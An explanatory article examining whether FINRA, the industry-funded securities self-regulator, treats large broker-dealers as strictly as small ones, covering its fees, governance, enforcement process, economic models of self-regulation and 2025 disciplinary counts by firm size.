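# Do industry-funded self-regulators discipline large members as strictly as small ones?

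## What is an industry-funded self-regulator, and what would equal treatment mean?

Some industries pay for a private body that writes their rules and punishes the firms that break them. Large members pay the most, which raises the question of whether the body disciplines them as strictly as small ones. The question became practical in July 2026, when Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

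A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that an industry runs and pays for, wholly or in part, and that writes and enforces rules for its members. Many SROs work under a government agency. In the American version that Thomas describes, firms have to join, the industry pays, and a supervising agency can direct or veto what the SRO does. The SRO's rules have the force of law, and a member who objects to a decision can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Congress has set up bodies of this kind for futures trading, power grid reliability and horse racing. Such an SRO binds firms much more strongly than a voluntary code of conduct does, because a firm cannot leave the SRO and stay in business.

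### FINRA's members, money and board

FINRA is the natural case to study because it has thousands of members of very unequal size and publishes its formal disciplinary actions. FINRA (2026) describes itself as a private, not-for-profit membership organization with duties under federal law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates the securities markets, oversees it. FINRA's members are broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. A broker-dealer must register with FINRA before doing business with the investing public, as must its registered representatives, the people who do that business for it.

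FINRA classifies firms with 1 to 150 representatives as small, those with 151 to 499 as mid-size, and those with 500 or more as large. At the end of 2025 it had 2,832 small members, 197 mid-size and 155 large. The large firms were 5% of the membership and had 83% of the representatives, while the median firm had 12 representatives. Of the large firms, 73 had between 500 and 1,000 representatives, so the category includes regional brokerages as well as the big Wall Street banks.

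FINRA gets no taxpayer money. Most of its funding comes from three fees based on a firm's revenue, trading and registered staff, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). FINRA expects operating revenue of $1,623 million in 2026, according to its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026). Regulatory fees, chiefly those three, make up about two thirds of that. Most of the rest comes from charges for services such as registration and qualification exams.

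The revenue-based fee, the Gross Income Assessment, works like an income tax, with a separate rate for each slice of revenue. Under FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule*, a firm in 2026 pays a flat $1,200 on its first $1 million, then 0.1827% on revenue from $1 million to $25 million and 0.3909% from $25 million to $50 million. The rate then falls to 0.0779% from $50 million to $100 million and 0.0549% from $100 million to $5 billion. It rises to 0.0597% from $5 billion to $25 billion and 0.1286% above that. Applying this schedule to three imaginary firms gives the following results.

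| Firm's annual revenue | Gross Income Assessment, 2026 | Fee as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $17,643 | 0.18% |
| $50 million | $142,773 | 0.29% |
| $10 billion | $5,856,823 | 0.06% |

The biggest firm pays about 330 times as much as the smallest, on a thousand times the revenue. Large members pay the most, but at a lower rate than mid-sized firms.

A payment of that size probably gives a single firm little leverage over FINRA. The $5.9 million in the last row is under 0.4% of FINRA's operating revenue. The trading and personnel fees would raise that share, but FINRA expected to add $165 million to its reserves in 2026 and had just returned $100 million of the previous year's fees to members. It could afford to lose one firm of this size, so if it depends on any members, it depends on the large firms as a group.

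FINRA budgets as though it will collect no fines, ignores them when it sets staff pay, and requires its board or the board's finance committee to approve any use of the money. These practices weaken one motive for fining firms too heavily, though members' fees still pay the salaries.

People usually describe FINRA's board as having 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas counts it that way, but FINRA's own figures are slightly inconsistent. One FINRA announcement lists 12 public seats, 10 industry seats and a seat for the chief executive on a board of 22, but those add up to 23. FINRA's board page lists 11 public seats, 10 industry seats and the chief executive, for a total of 22. The figure of 12 is therefore right only if it includes the chief executive as a public governor, and otherwise public governors outnumber industry governors by one.

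A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or a self-regulatory organization, but past ties are allowed. In 2026, the public governors included a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, and the chair was an industry governor from Raymond James Financial, a large brokerage group.

Member firms elect seven of the board's ten industry governors, three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms, and each firm votes only within its own size class. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) lists 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones that April, which works out to one elected governor for every 52 large firms and one for every 949 small firms. Large firms thus have more governors per firm, but they have fewer per representative, with roughly 180,000 representatives for each large-firm seat and 20,000 for each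 small-firm seat. Whether large firms have too much say depends a lot on whether one thinks a board should represent firms or the people who work for them as representatives.

FINRA's board may soon lose its public majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that FINRA filed a proposal with the SEC on November 2, 2026, under which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two on a board of 13 to 20. The public majority goes back to a 1996 SEC order that required substantial public representation. The SEC had found that FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, failed to enforce some of its rules properly, and that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, which the NASD then owned, had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. FINRA now argues that the sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflicts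 behind that order, and that an industry majority would bring in more expertise.

The SEC oversees FINRA regardless of who controls FINRA's board. With limited exceptions, FINRA's rules need SEC approval, and the SEC can add to or delete from them on its own authority. The SEC also hears appeals from FINRA's disciplinary decisions and brings its own cases against broker-dealers.

### A disciplinary case from complaint to court

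Suppose a customer complains to FINRA that her broker has been trading in her account mainly to earn commissions. FINRA's *Enforcement* explains that investigations start from such complaints, as well as from automated surveillance, examinations of firms, the firms' own filings, anonymous tips and referrals from other regulators. Staff gather documents and may demand testimony. They can then drop the case, pass it to another regulator, send the firm a warning called a Cautionary Action Letter, or refer the case to the Enforcement department.

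When FINRA's Enforcement department receives a referral, it writes to the firm and offers an introductory meeting. Near the end of its review, it offers a second meeting, where the firm can dispute the facts before anyone recommends a charge. The attorney on the case then recommends formal action, informal action or no action. FINRA acknowledges that a significant number of matters each year end with no action.

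Informal action means a Cautionary Action Letter, which does not appear on BrokerCheck, the public database where investors look up a firm's history. Staff send one when they conclude that a firm broke a rule but that the misconduct does not merit formal discipline. They may do so if no customer lost money, if the firm has already compensated those who did, or if it cooperated substantially or fixed the problem on its own initiative. These are sensible reasons for leniency, but a firm with spare cash and a big compliance department can meet them more easily than a firm of 12 people. The rule could therefore favor large firms in practice even though size is not one of its criteria.

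Formal action normally begins with a settlement offer. The firm can accept it, reject it or bargain over the charges and the penalty. If the two sides agree, the firm signs a Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent, in which it accepts FINRA's findings without admitting or denying them. The Office of Disciplinary Affairs, an internal office that takes no part in investigations, reviews the terms for fairness and consistency. Once it approves them, FINRA publishes the settlement.

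If the talks fail, staff usually tell the firm what charges they propose and what evidence they have, and the firm can argue in writing against the charges. Lawyers call this the Wells process. If Enforcement still wants to file a complaint, it needs approval from the Office of Disciplinary Affairs. The complaint becomes public once it is filed. A hearing panel then decides whether the firm committed the violation and sets any sanction.

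Either side can appeal a panel's decision, first to the National Adjudicatory Council, a body inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals. The council can also review a decision that neither side has appealed, and it develops FINRA's Sanction Guidelines. Its members come from inside and outside the industry. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2025) lists a law professor and a retiree among the council's new non-industry members, alongside an industry member from a trading firm.

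FINRA appears open to outside recommendations for changing its enforcement process. Experts quoted in Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* said the changes could make it easier for firms to earn credit for cooperating.

The possible sanctions, from mildest to most severe, run roughly as follows:

- a censure, which is a formal reprimand on the public record;
- a fine;
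- restitution to customers, or disgorgement, which means giving up the profits of the misconduct;
- an undertaking, in which the firm commits itself to fixing whatever caused the violation;
- a suspension;
- a bar, which excludes a person from the industry, or expulsion, which does the same to a firm.

In practice FINRA combines sanctions, and a settlement might include a censure, a fine and restitution. The Sanction Guidelines recommend a range for each typical violation and list the factors that justify going above or below it. Expulsion is rare. FINRA expelled four firms in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*.

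### Four meanings of "as strictly"

Take two firms, one with 20 representatives and one with 5,000, and suppose that each commits the same violation and does the same harm to customers. A claim that the regulator treats them equally strictly could mean any of these:

1. Equal detection: the regulator is as likely to discover the violation at one firm as at the other.
2. Equal charging: once staff know about it, they are as likely to bring a formal charge.
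3. Equal sanctions: once they have charged it, the penalty is the same.
4. Equal deterrence: the prospect of punishment weighs as heavily on each firm, given its means.

Detection, charging and sanctions combine into one quantity, the punishment that a firm should expect, on average, for a violation:

expected sanction = chance of detection × chance of a charge if detected × sanction if charged

With a 40% chance of detection, a 50% chance of a charge after that and a fine of $100,000, the expected sanction is $20,000. Halve the chance of a charge and it falls to $10,000, exactly as it would if the regulator had halved the fine. A firm that wants lenient treatment has no reason to care which factor shrinks. (The formula is easiest to read in dollars. It works just as well for days of suspension, but the two don't add up to a single number without some exchange rate between them.)

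A size gap is a difference in how strictly large and small firms are treated for the same violation and the same harm. A firm's expected sanction is the chance that its violation is discovered, times the chance that it is then charged, times the fine it would pay, so a gap in one factor can cancel or outweigh a gap in another. For example, if a large firm is 1.2 times as likely as a small one to have a violation discovered, half as likely to be charged once it is discovered, and fined 1.5 times as much if charged, its expected sanction is 1.2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.9 times the small firm's. Someone who compared only the fines would wrongly conclude that the regulator was stricter with large firms overall.

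Equal deterrence is a different standard, and it can conflict with equal sanctions. A $100,000 fine is 2% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $5 million and 0.001% for one that takes in $10 billion. To take the same share from the larger firm, the regulator would have to fine it $200 million for the same misconduct.

If firms simply weigh costs against gains, there is little reason to scale fines to firm size, because deterrence depends on the size of the sanction relative to the gain. A violation that earns $50,000 and carries an expected sanction of $60,000 leaves a firm $10,000 worse off on average, whether the firm is rich or poor. The case for scaling fines is that firms don't always weigh costs and gains this way. Executives at a $10 billion company may never hear about a $100,000 fine, let alone change a profitable practice because of it. For small firms, fines are limited by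 what the firm can pay, and increasing a fine past the point of bankruptcy adds no deterrence.

Equal detection, charging and sanctions are the better test for the narrower question of favoritism. If a regulator fined every firm $100,000 for the same offense, critics could fairly object that the fine was trivial to large members, but the regulator would not be treating them more leniently. How far penalties should rise with a firm's means is a separate policy choice.

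### The selection problem

Outsiders can mostly see only one of the three factors. FINRA keeps its investigations confidential but publishes settlements, complaints and decisions. When it presents its yearly totals, it cautions that formal actions omit the many investigations that ended informally or with no action. The public cases are therefore not a random sample of violations. Because of this selection problem, comparing them can hide a real difference in how large and small firms are treated, or produce a false one.

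An invented example shows how a gap in treatment can be hidden. Small firms commit 100 violations in total, and large firms commit 100 identical ones. The regulator discovers 40 in each group. Staff charge 30 of those at small firms but only 10 at large firms, and close the rest without making them public.

| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 40 | 40 |
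| Charged | 30 | 10 |
| Average fine per charged case | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected sanction per violation | $15,000 | $5,000 |

A violation costs a small firm three times as much as it costs a large one, but a researcher who saw only published cases would find an average fine of $50,000 in both groups and might well report that the regulator is even-handed.

A regulator can even look harsher toward large firms because it doesn't charge them for minor violations. Suppose that half of the 40 detected violations in each group are serious and half are minor, and that the regulator fines any firm $100,000 for a serious violation and $20,000 for a minor one. It charges small firms for all their violations but large firms only for the serious ones. The average published fine is then $60,000 for small firms and $100,000 for large ones. This is a reason to be wary of treating high average fines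 against large firms as proof of toughness.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. For example, if the small-firm cases that reach the public record involve more outright fraud, even an unbiased regulator will impose more bars and expulsions on small firms. A researcher who cannot measure how serious each violation was will mistake this difference in conduct for a difference in treatment.

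Counts of disciplinary actions can support opposite conclusions, depending on what they are divided by. Suppose that large firms accounted for 40% of all disciplinary actions (another invented figure). They are 5% of FINRA's members, so their share of actions would be about eight times their share of firms. But they have 83% of the representatives, so their share of actions would be only about half their share of representatives. The right divisor is the number of violations, which nobody knows.

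A convincing test therefore needs evidence about violations that does not depend on the regulator's decision to charge. Random inspections would provide it if the inspectors recorded everything they found, and so would the confidential files on matters that FINRA closed. Without either source, researchers can match published cases by type of violation and harm to customers. This makes the comparison of sanctions much fairer, but it does not show what happened to violations that never became cases.

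## Why might a self-regulator be softer, or harder, on its largest members?

Published cases leave out most of what a regulator decides, so it helps to work out in advance where favoritism would appear if it existed. A self-regulator has plausible reasons both to go easy on its largest members and to be tougher on them. These reasons affect different stages of a case, and several could apply to one regulator at once.

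### Reasons for leniency

The most familiar worry is that a regulator may depend on a few members for money. It does if losing one or two of them would force it to cut back its work, which requires payments to be concentrated and payers to have some way to stop paying. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each payer's share of the total, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the result, which gives an effective number of payers. Five equal payers give an effective number of 5. If one of 51 members pays half the budget and the other 50 pay 1% each, the effective number is 3.9, so funding is about as concentrated as it would be with four equal payers.

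FINRA's current fee increases give an idea of how much it relies on large firms as a group. It is raising fees in stages up to 2029, when the median large firm will pay about $415,000 more a year, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Files to Raise Fees Starting in 2025* (2024). The DI Wire's *FINRA Seeks to Raise Financial Member Fees in 2025* gives increases of about $82,500 for a mid-size firm and $4,135 for a small one. Multiplying these figures by the number of firms in each class suggests that large firms will bear roughly 70% of the increase.

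Large firms can't easily threaten to withhold their fees, because a broker-dealer that stops paying FINRA has to leave the business. And if a scandal drives customers from one large broker to another, FINRA still collects most of the fee revenue. So FINRA has more to fear from large firms jointly opposing its next fee increase than from losing any one member. This pressure would probably reach FINRA's leaders before the attorney on a case. It would affect how much they spend on enforcement, which practices they investigate, and whether they approve a charge against a firm that pays a large share of the fees. If it does, the chance that a detected violation leads to a charge should fall as a firm's share of the fees rises.

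Large firms can also influence a self-regulator from within. Besides electing governors, members sit on advisory and regional committees, and their representatives can serve as adjudicators in certain disciplinary cases, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Adjudicators could affect sanctions in individual cases, but committees and the board can act much earlier by shaping rules and enforcement priorities. If a rule is never proposed, no firm can violate it, so this kind of leniency would not appear in disciplinary records. Where rules do exist, a sign of influence would be weak enforcement of those that bind influential firms and strict enforcement of those that protect them.

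The SEC's 1996 findings against the NASD fit this pattern. The SEC criticized the influence of market makers, the dealers who quote prices at which they will buy and sell a stock, including their influence on the disciplinary process. It also criticized the NASD for its emphasis on policing the Small Order Execution System, which filled small orders automatically at the market makers' quotes, and for failing to enforce its rules on when market makers could withdraw from quoting. Market makers were a powerful group but not simply the largest firms, so this is better evidence about influence than about size. Some people think FINRA has since moved too far from the industry. Peirce argues in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that its governance makes it less accountable to its members than a true SRO would be. If so, inside influence should be weaker now than in 1996.

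Large firms' better lawyers could win them lenient treatment even from a regulator that nobody influences. Suppose an enforcement team has 3,000 hours, enough to settle ten cases against small firms at 300 hours each or to litigate one case against a large firm that contests every point. If managers judge the team by the number of cases it finishes, it has a reason to choose the ten small cases. A large firm's lawyers have also usually bargained with the same staff before. When staff decide whether to charge and negotiate settlements, these advantages should lead to more dropped cases, milder charges and smaller penalties relative to the harm. The gap between large and small firms should be widest where the case depends on a judgment, such as whether a firm supervised its brokers reasonably, and narrow where a database shows that a report arrived late.

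Finally, expelling a firm with five million customers would cause far more disruption than expelling one with 500. The large firm's customers would have to move their accounts, perhaps during a market panic, and thousands of innocent employees would lose their jobs. This concern affects only the sanction, mainly the choice between a fine and exclusion. One would expect large firms to pay fines and promise reforms in cases where small firms face suspension or expulsion. This is hard to test because so few firms are suspended or expelled. In 2025 FINRA expelled one firm and suspended four, out of about 3,200, while it barred 187 individuals and suspended 235. Sanctions against individuals can also affect small firms much more than large ones. Barring the owner of a 12-person brokerage may close it, whereas barring one broker at a firm with 5,000 has little effect on the firm.

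### A model of why self-regulators are lax

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, built an influential mathematical model of an SRO's enforcement. In it, a customer hires a broker to make an investment. Only the broker sees how the investment turns out, so a dishonest broker can report a bad result and keep the difference. The order of moves is:

1. The SRO decides what share of bad results it will investigate and how heavily it will punish liars.
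2. The government sees this choice and decides whether to add investigations of its own.
3. Each customer offers a broker a contract or puts the money elsewhere.
4. The investment succeeds or fails, the broker reports a result, and the regulators investigate some of the bad reports.

The self-regulator maximizes the total welfare of brokers, while the government maximizes the total welfare of customers. Customers pay for all investigations, and a government investigation costs more than one by the self-regulator.

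A customer can keep a broker honest through the threat of an investigation or through a success fee, a payment the broker gets only after reporting a good result. If a liar who is caught ends up with nothing, honesty pays as long as:

value of the success fee ≥ (1 − chance of investigation) × value of what a liar could keep

Fewer investigations therefore mean a higher fee. Lax enforcement works like a price-fixing agreement, because brokers who would otherwise compete all collect more. The self-regulator still wants some enforcement, since customers will invest elsewhere if the fee gets too high.

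*Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) assigns numbers to the model for a laboratory experiment. In the main version, an investment succeeds 25% of the time, returning 200, and returns 20 if it fails. An investigation costs the SRO 10 and the government 40. The payoffs below come from the paper, and the fees and shares of customers follow from its assumptions.

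| Who investigates, and what share of bad results | Success fee | Customers who invest | Brokers' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| SRO, 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| SRO, 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |
| Government, 67% | 20 | 35% | 8 | 6 |

Without the threat of government action, the SRO would choose an investigation rate of 32%, which is best for brokers, even though customers would be much better off at 67%. If the SRO chooses 32% under that threat, the government does best by adding another 32% of its own, and the expense of those extra investigations helps reduce the brokers' payoff from 17 to 10. If the SRO chooses 67%, the government investigates no one and the brokers get 11, so the SRO chooses 67%.

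In the experiment, 168 people played the SRO or the government for ten rounds. By the last few rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs made the choices the theory predicts, compared with the 11% expected from random choice. People playing the SRO, who had to anticipate the government's response, made most of the mistakes. The experiment shows that people can learn to play the game when they can see the payoffs, but it is weak evidence about real regulators, who don't have their payoffs written down for them.

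The good result also depends on the government seeing how strict the SRO really is. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) changes the model so that the SRO can announce one level of enforcement and carry out another. The SRO then leaves all the investigating to the government, whose costs are higher. In a laboratory version of this game, 75% to 85% of pairs reached that outcome in the last few rounds. Van Koten concludes that the government should check that an SRO does what it has announced, but need not repeat the SRO's investigations.

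None of these results concern firm size. The brokers in the model are identical, and the SRO gives their welfare equal weight and investigates them all at the same rate. The model can explain why an SRO might be too lenient with everyone, but not why it would treat large and small members differently. *The self-regulation of investment bankers*, a law article based on every FINRA disciplinary matter from January 2008 to June 2013, found that FINRA sanctioned remarkably few investment bankers. This might likewise be a sign of general laxity, and does not by itself mean that FINRA treats large banks better than small ones.

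Adding large firms to the model and giving them more votes isn't enough to explain leniency toward them. Suppose an SRO investigated large brokers less often than small ones, and customers knew it. Customers could keep a small broker honest with a lower success fee, so large firms would lose business to small ones. For leniency to benefit large firms, customers must be unaware of it or have other reasons to stay, such as better research or a familiar brand. Both seem likely in practice, and few investors know how often FINRA investigates their broker. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000), an earlier version of the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, also found that enforcement becomes stricter as customers' alternatives to the SRO's members improve.

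### Reasons for strictness

Large firms have reasons to want a tough regulator. When a few members misbehave, the whole industry may face heavier regulation or customers who demand more assurances (Oxford Law Blogs, 2016). Large brokers would bear most of these costs because they do most of the business. This gives each of them a reason to support strict policing of small firms, whose frauds could damage everyone's reputation, and to want the other large firms policed too.

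Concern for reputation can also lead to a cover-up. An SRO that expects a newspaper to reveal a scandal will want to act first, but one that expects the scandal to stay hidden may prefer to keep it that way. An SRO that is strict to protect its reputation is therefore likely to be strictest in cases that outsiders already know about or will probably discover. Even honest enforcement by an SRO can harm customers. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that the threat of SRO investigations can replace the penalties that customers would otherwise impose on brokers with bad reputations, leaving brokers better off and customers worse off.

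Large firms are also more visible. Suppose two firms each overcharge 1% of their customers, and each victim has a 1% chance of complaining. A firm with 1,000 customers has 10 victims and about a 10% chance of at least one complaint. A firm with 100,000 customers has 1,000 victims and is almost certain to receive a complaint. The larger firm has also done more harm, so its higher chance of detection is partly justified. FINRA received about 15,000 investor complaints in 2025, so this visibility could make a real difference to detection.

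A self-regulator may also be harder on large members because their cases attract publicity. In 2022 the record FINRA fine was $70 million, against the online brokerage Robinhood, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra sanctions reform means larger firms could see tougher penalties* (2022). No small firm could pay a fine like that. Even if FINRA gains nothing financially from fines, its leaders may want to show Congress and the public that they are willing to discipline well-known firms, and an attorney may want a famous case on a résumé. These motives would raise both the chance of a charge and the size of the fine, mostly in cases that journalists will understand. They would have little effect on how FINRA treats obscure violations that harm just as many people.

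Rivals may press for enforcement too. A large broker can report a competitor's misconduct, and its compliance staff will often know where to look. Small firms can be targets as well as complainants, as the NASD's policing of small orders suggests. Economists have long worried that self-regulatory powers can create barriers to entry and raise the profits of established firms, as a survey on FindLaw explains. An SRO that served its large members this way might be suitably strict with them but too harsh with everyone else. A comparison of large and small firms would not distinguish this from leniency toward the large ones.

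Small firms may also get more severe sanctions because they behave worse. At a firm with 12 brokers, the compliance officer might also be the owner and the top salesperson, which leaves nobody with much independence to stop a bad trade. A large firm can pay for surveillance software and a separate compliance department, though it also has more branches where a problem can go unnoticed. If small firms do behave worse, they should have more cases per representative, but the difference in sanctions should disappear once researchers compare cases with similar violations and harm.

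### A fine that ruins one firm and not another

Imagine a small firm and a large one that could each save $40,000 a year by skipping a required check on trades at one branch. The branches and the potential harm to customers are identical. A firm that skips the check has a 10% chance each year of a $250,000 fine. The small firm has only $200,000 to spare, so a fine would force it to close, and the owner would lose a business worth $1 million.

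| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving from skipping the check | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Chance of a fine each year | 10% | 10% |
| Fine | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Money available to pay it | $200,000 | $500 million |
| Loss if fined | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected result of skipping the check | −$60,000 | +$15,000 |

The small firm is better off doing the check, while the large firm comes out $15,000 ahead in an average year by skipping it and paying any fines. This happens even though the regulator treats the two identically throughout. To deter the large firm, the fine would have to exceed $400,000, because a 10% chance of a $400,000 fine only offsets the $40,000 the firm saves by skipping the check.

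If the regulator reduced the small firm's fine to $50,000, the firm would survive, but its expected loss would be only $5,000, so skipping the check would be profitable. Even a fine of $200,000, the most it can afford, would deter it only if the chance of a fine rose above 20%. A regulator that doesn't want to close small firms over ordinary violations may have to inspect them more often.

The comparison also assumes that whoever makes the decision bears the loss. In the small firm, the owner probably does both. In a large company, shareholders ultimately pay corporate fines, as a Heritage Foundation paper on corporate liability notes, while the manager who saved $40,000 may keep the bonus. The fine deters that manager only if shareholders or senior executives then press him or her to change.

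*Regulatory Notice 22-20* (2022) introduced separate fine ranges in FINRA's guidelines for small firms and for mid-size and large ones. The highest recommended range had previously stopped at $310,000. FINRA removed the upper limit for mid-size and large firms in nine guidelines, including those for fraud, excessive trading and systemic failures of supervision. It set $5,000 as the lowest starting point for any range but left most small-firm ranges otherwise unchanged. Adjudicators can use the range for the other size group if it would be a better deterrent. Since September 2022, FINRA's policy has therefore been to fine large firms more than small ones for many of the same violations. Evidence that it does so would show that FINRA follows its guidelines, but very little about whether it is lenient.

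### Telling the explanations apart

If large firms get lighter penalties in matched cases, the cause could be their fees, their influence inside the SRO or their lawyers. A comparison with the SEC can help separate the effect of lawyers from the other two, because brokers can hire the same lawyers to fight the SEC but do not pay it membership fees or elect its commissioners.

| Explanation | Would the SEC show the same pattern? | Where the pattern should be strongest |
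|---|---|---|
| SRO depends on large firms' fees | No | SROs with few effective payers |
| Large firms have votes and committee seats | No | Rules that mainly bind the firms with influence |
| Large firms have better lawyers | Yes | Cases that turn on a disputed judgment |
| Regulator fears disruption | Yes | Suspensions and expulsions, with little gap in fines |
| Regulator wants publicity | Yes, with large firms treated more strictly | Cases that the press already covers |
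| Small firms behave worse | Yes, in raw counts | Nowhere, after matching by violation and harm |

A difference between FINRA and the SEC could still reflect the cases each takes. Ideally, two regulators would judge the same firm under the same rules. Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* describes a study of American banks that comes close, because the law makes federal and state supervisors take turns overseeing each bank at fixed intervals. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Since the banks were the same, the supervisors must have differed. Both were government bodies, so leniency does not require industry control.

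The results of contested hearings could also reveal leniency at the charging stage. If FINRA's staff demand stronger evidence before charging a large firm, they should win more of the cases they bring against large firms. Better defense lawyers would lower that win rate, so a low rate would be hard to interpret. But if FINRA won more often against large firms despite their better lawyers, that would suggest its staff had been declining to bring weaker cases against them.

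## What do FINRA's own cases and fines show?

The most direct count of FINRA's cases by firm size comes from CSG Law, a law firm with a securities enforcement practice. It counted 103 formal disciplinary actions against small firms in 2025, 27% more than in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). Actions against large firms fell by more than 30% over the same period, and FINRA's total, which includes cases against individuals, fell by 127, or about 23%.

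CSG Law also reports that actions against small firms have risen four years in a row and are now more than 90% above their 2020 level, while actions against large firms are down roughly 32%. A FINRA spokesperson told InvestmentNews that there "most certainly has not been a 90% increase" and that FINRA's own analysis indicated "a far more modest increase". The article gives no figure from FINRA's analysis.

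The two sides agree that actions against small firms rose but disagree about how much. They could both be counting honestly, because the numbers are small enough that a different definition can change the percentage a lot. If 103 is 90% more than the 2020 figure, the 2020 figure was about 54. If, for example, FINRA's definition included 40 cases each year that CSG Law leaves out, the increase would be from 94 to 143, or only 52%. FINRA's published totals use a broader definition than the law firms' totals. That could explain the dispute, but this is a guess.

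The fall in large-firm cases does not by itself suggest special treatment, because it roughly matches the fall in actions against everyone other than small firms. CSG Law's percentages imply that total actions fell from about 552 in 2024 to about 425 in 2025, while actions against small firms rose from 81 to 103. Actions against everyone else, including individuals and mid-size firms as well as large ones, therefore fell from about 471 to 322, or 32%. The rise in actions against small firms still needs explaining.

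Small-firm executives explain this by saying that FINRA needs to keep up its number of cases and that small firms lack the money to fight back. Two of them made related complaints in Financial Planning's *FINRA goes quiet on beat as caseload plunges*. One said that examiners would spend months at a time at his firm, and the other that FINRA often fixated on minor violations rather than major fraud. But FINRA's caseload fell sharply in 2025, which counts against the idea that it was trying to keep its numbers up. A weaker version of the theory is still possible, since a department that is bringing fewer cases may drop the slow ones first and keep those that settle quickly. The numbers would also look the same if small firms simply broke more rules.

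Lisa Colone, who chairs CSG Law's securities enforcement group and was once chief counsel of FINRA's enforcement department, concedes that there could be legitimate reasons for the increase. Her firm's article still advises small brokerages to prepare to defend themselves vigorously, but law firms have a financial interest in that advice because they sell such defense. FINRA also has an interest, in showing that the increase is legitimate.

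### Cases per firm and cases per representative

Eversheds Sutherland, another law firm, counted 431 disciplinary actions of all kinds in 2025 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Small firms' 103 actions are about 24% of that total. This share looks low given that small firms make up 89% of FINRA's members, but high given that they have only 9% of the representatives.

InvestmentNews gives the percentage change in large-firm cases but not the number of cases. The table shows how many cases large firms would need to have had for their rate to equal that of small firms, using four measures of size and FINRA's figures for 2025.

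| Measure of size | Small firms | Large firms | Large-firm cases needed to match the small-firm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 2,832 | 155 | 6 |
| Share of executed customer stock orders | 24% | 66% | about 280 |
| Representatives | 60,329 | 540,984 | 924 |
| Branches | 8,832 | 128,529 | 1,499 |

Large firms very probably had at least six cases. FINRA imposed ten fines of $1 million or more in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, and few small firms could pay that much. But large firms cannot have had 924 cases, because that is more than twice the total number of actions FINRA brought. Even if all 328 actions that were not against small firms had been against large firms, rather than individuals or mid-size firms, large firms would have had 0.6 cases per 1,000 representatives, compared with 1.7 for small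 firms.

In 2025, a large firm was more likely than a small one to face a case, but small firms faced at least 2.8 times as many cases per representative. Neither comparison requires the exact number of large firms.

Neither divisor is right for every rule. Brokers commit some violations one at a time, such as trading excessively in a customer's account, and a firm with 100 times as many brokers has about 100 times as many chances for this to happen. Other duties fall on the firm as a whole. Every broker-dealer needs written supervisory procedures, so small firms have 2,832 sets that could be inadequate and large firms have 155. If all firms were equally careful, small ones would still have far more violations of these firm-wide duties per representative. A breakdown of the 103 cases by rule would help a great deal, and FINRA could publish one with little effort.

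FINRA also classifies firms by their number of representatives. Small firms have 9% of the representatives but carried out 24% of customers' stock orders, which suggests that some of them are big businesses with few staff. A case against a trading company with 140 representatives counts as a small-firm case even if the company has a large share of some market.

Firms also move between size classes, which complicates comparisons over time. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, 13 firms grew from mid-size to large and three shrank from large to mid-size. In a class of 155 firms, that is about one in ten. If a firm with a long disciplinary record hires enough people to change class, its future cases count in the new class.

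Adjusting for the number of firms in each class makes the rise in cases against small firms slightly steeper and the decline for large firms slightly milder. FINRA had 3,079 small members and 165 large ones at the end of 2020, and since then the number of small members has fallen by 8% and the number of large ones by 6%. On CSG Law's contested figures, cases per 100 small firms rose from 1.8 to 3.6, while cases per large firm fell by about 28%.

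### Why published totals disagree

Anyone who looks up how many cases FINRA brought in a given year will find at least two answers.

| Year | FINRA's own total | Eversheds Sutherland's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 808 | 560 |
| 2021 | 782 | 534 |
| 2022 | 743 | 463 |
| 2023 | 610 | about 452 |
| 2024 | 730 | 552 |

FINRA's total includes minor rule violations, for which it has a quick procedure with fines of up to $2,500, and cases it resolves for stock exchanges that hire it to police their markets. Eversheds Sutherland compiles its total from FINRA's monthly disciplinary reports, press releases and online databases. The 2020 to 2022 figures come from InvestmentNews' *Finra fines, restitution and enforcement actions all declined last year, study says*. The 2024 figure comes from ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's top 5 fine categories 2024* (2025), and the 2023 figure is calculated from the 22% increase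 reported there.

The choice of count affects trends as well as levels. From 2022 to 2023, FINRA's total fell by 18% and the law firm's by about 2%. From 2020 to 2024, FINRA's fell by 10% and the law firm's by 1%. The choice could also affect a comparison by firm size. Cases brought for exchanges probably involve trading firms more often than neighborhood brokerages, so a count that omits those cases might make FINRA look softer on large firms than it is.

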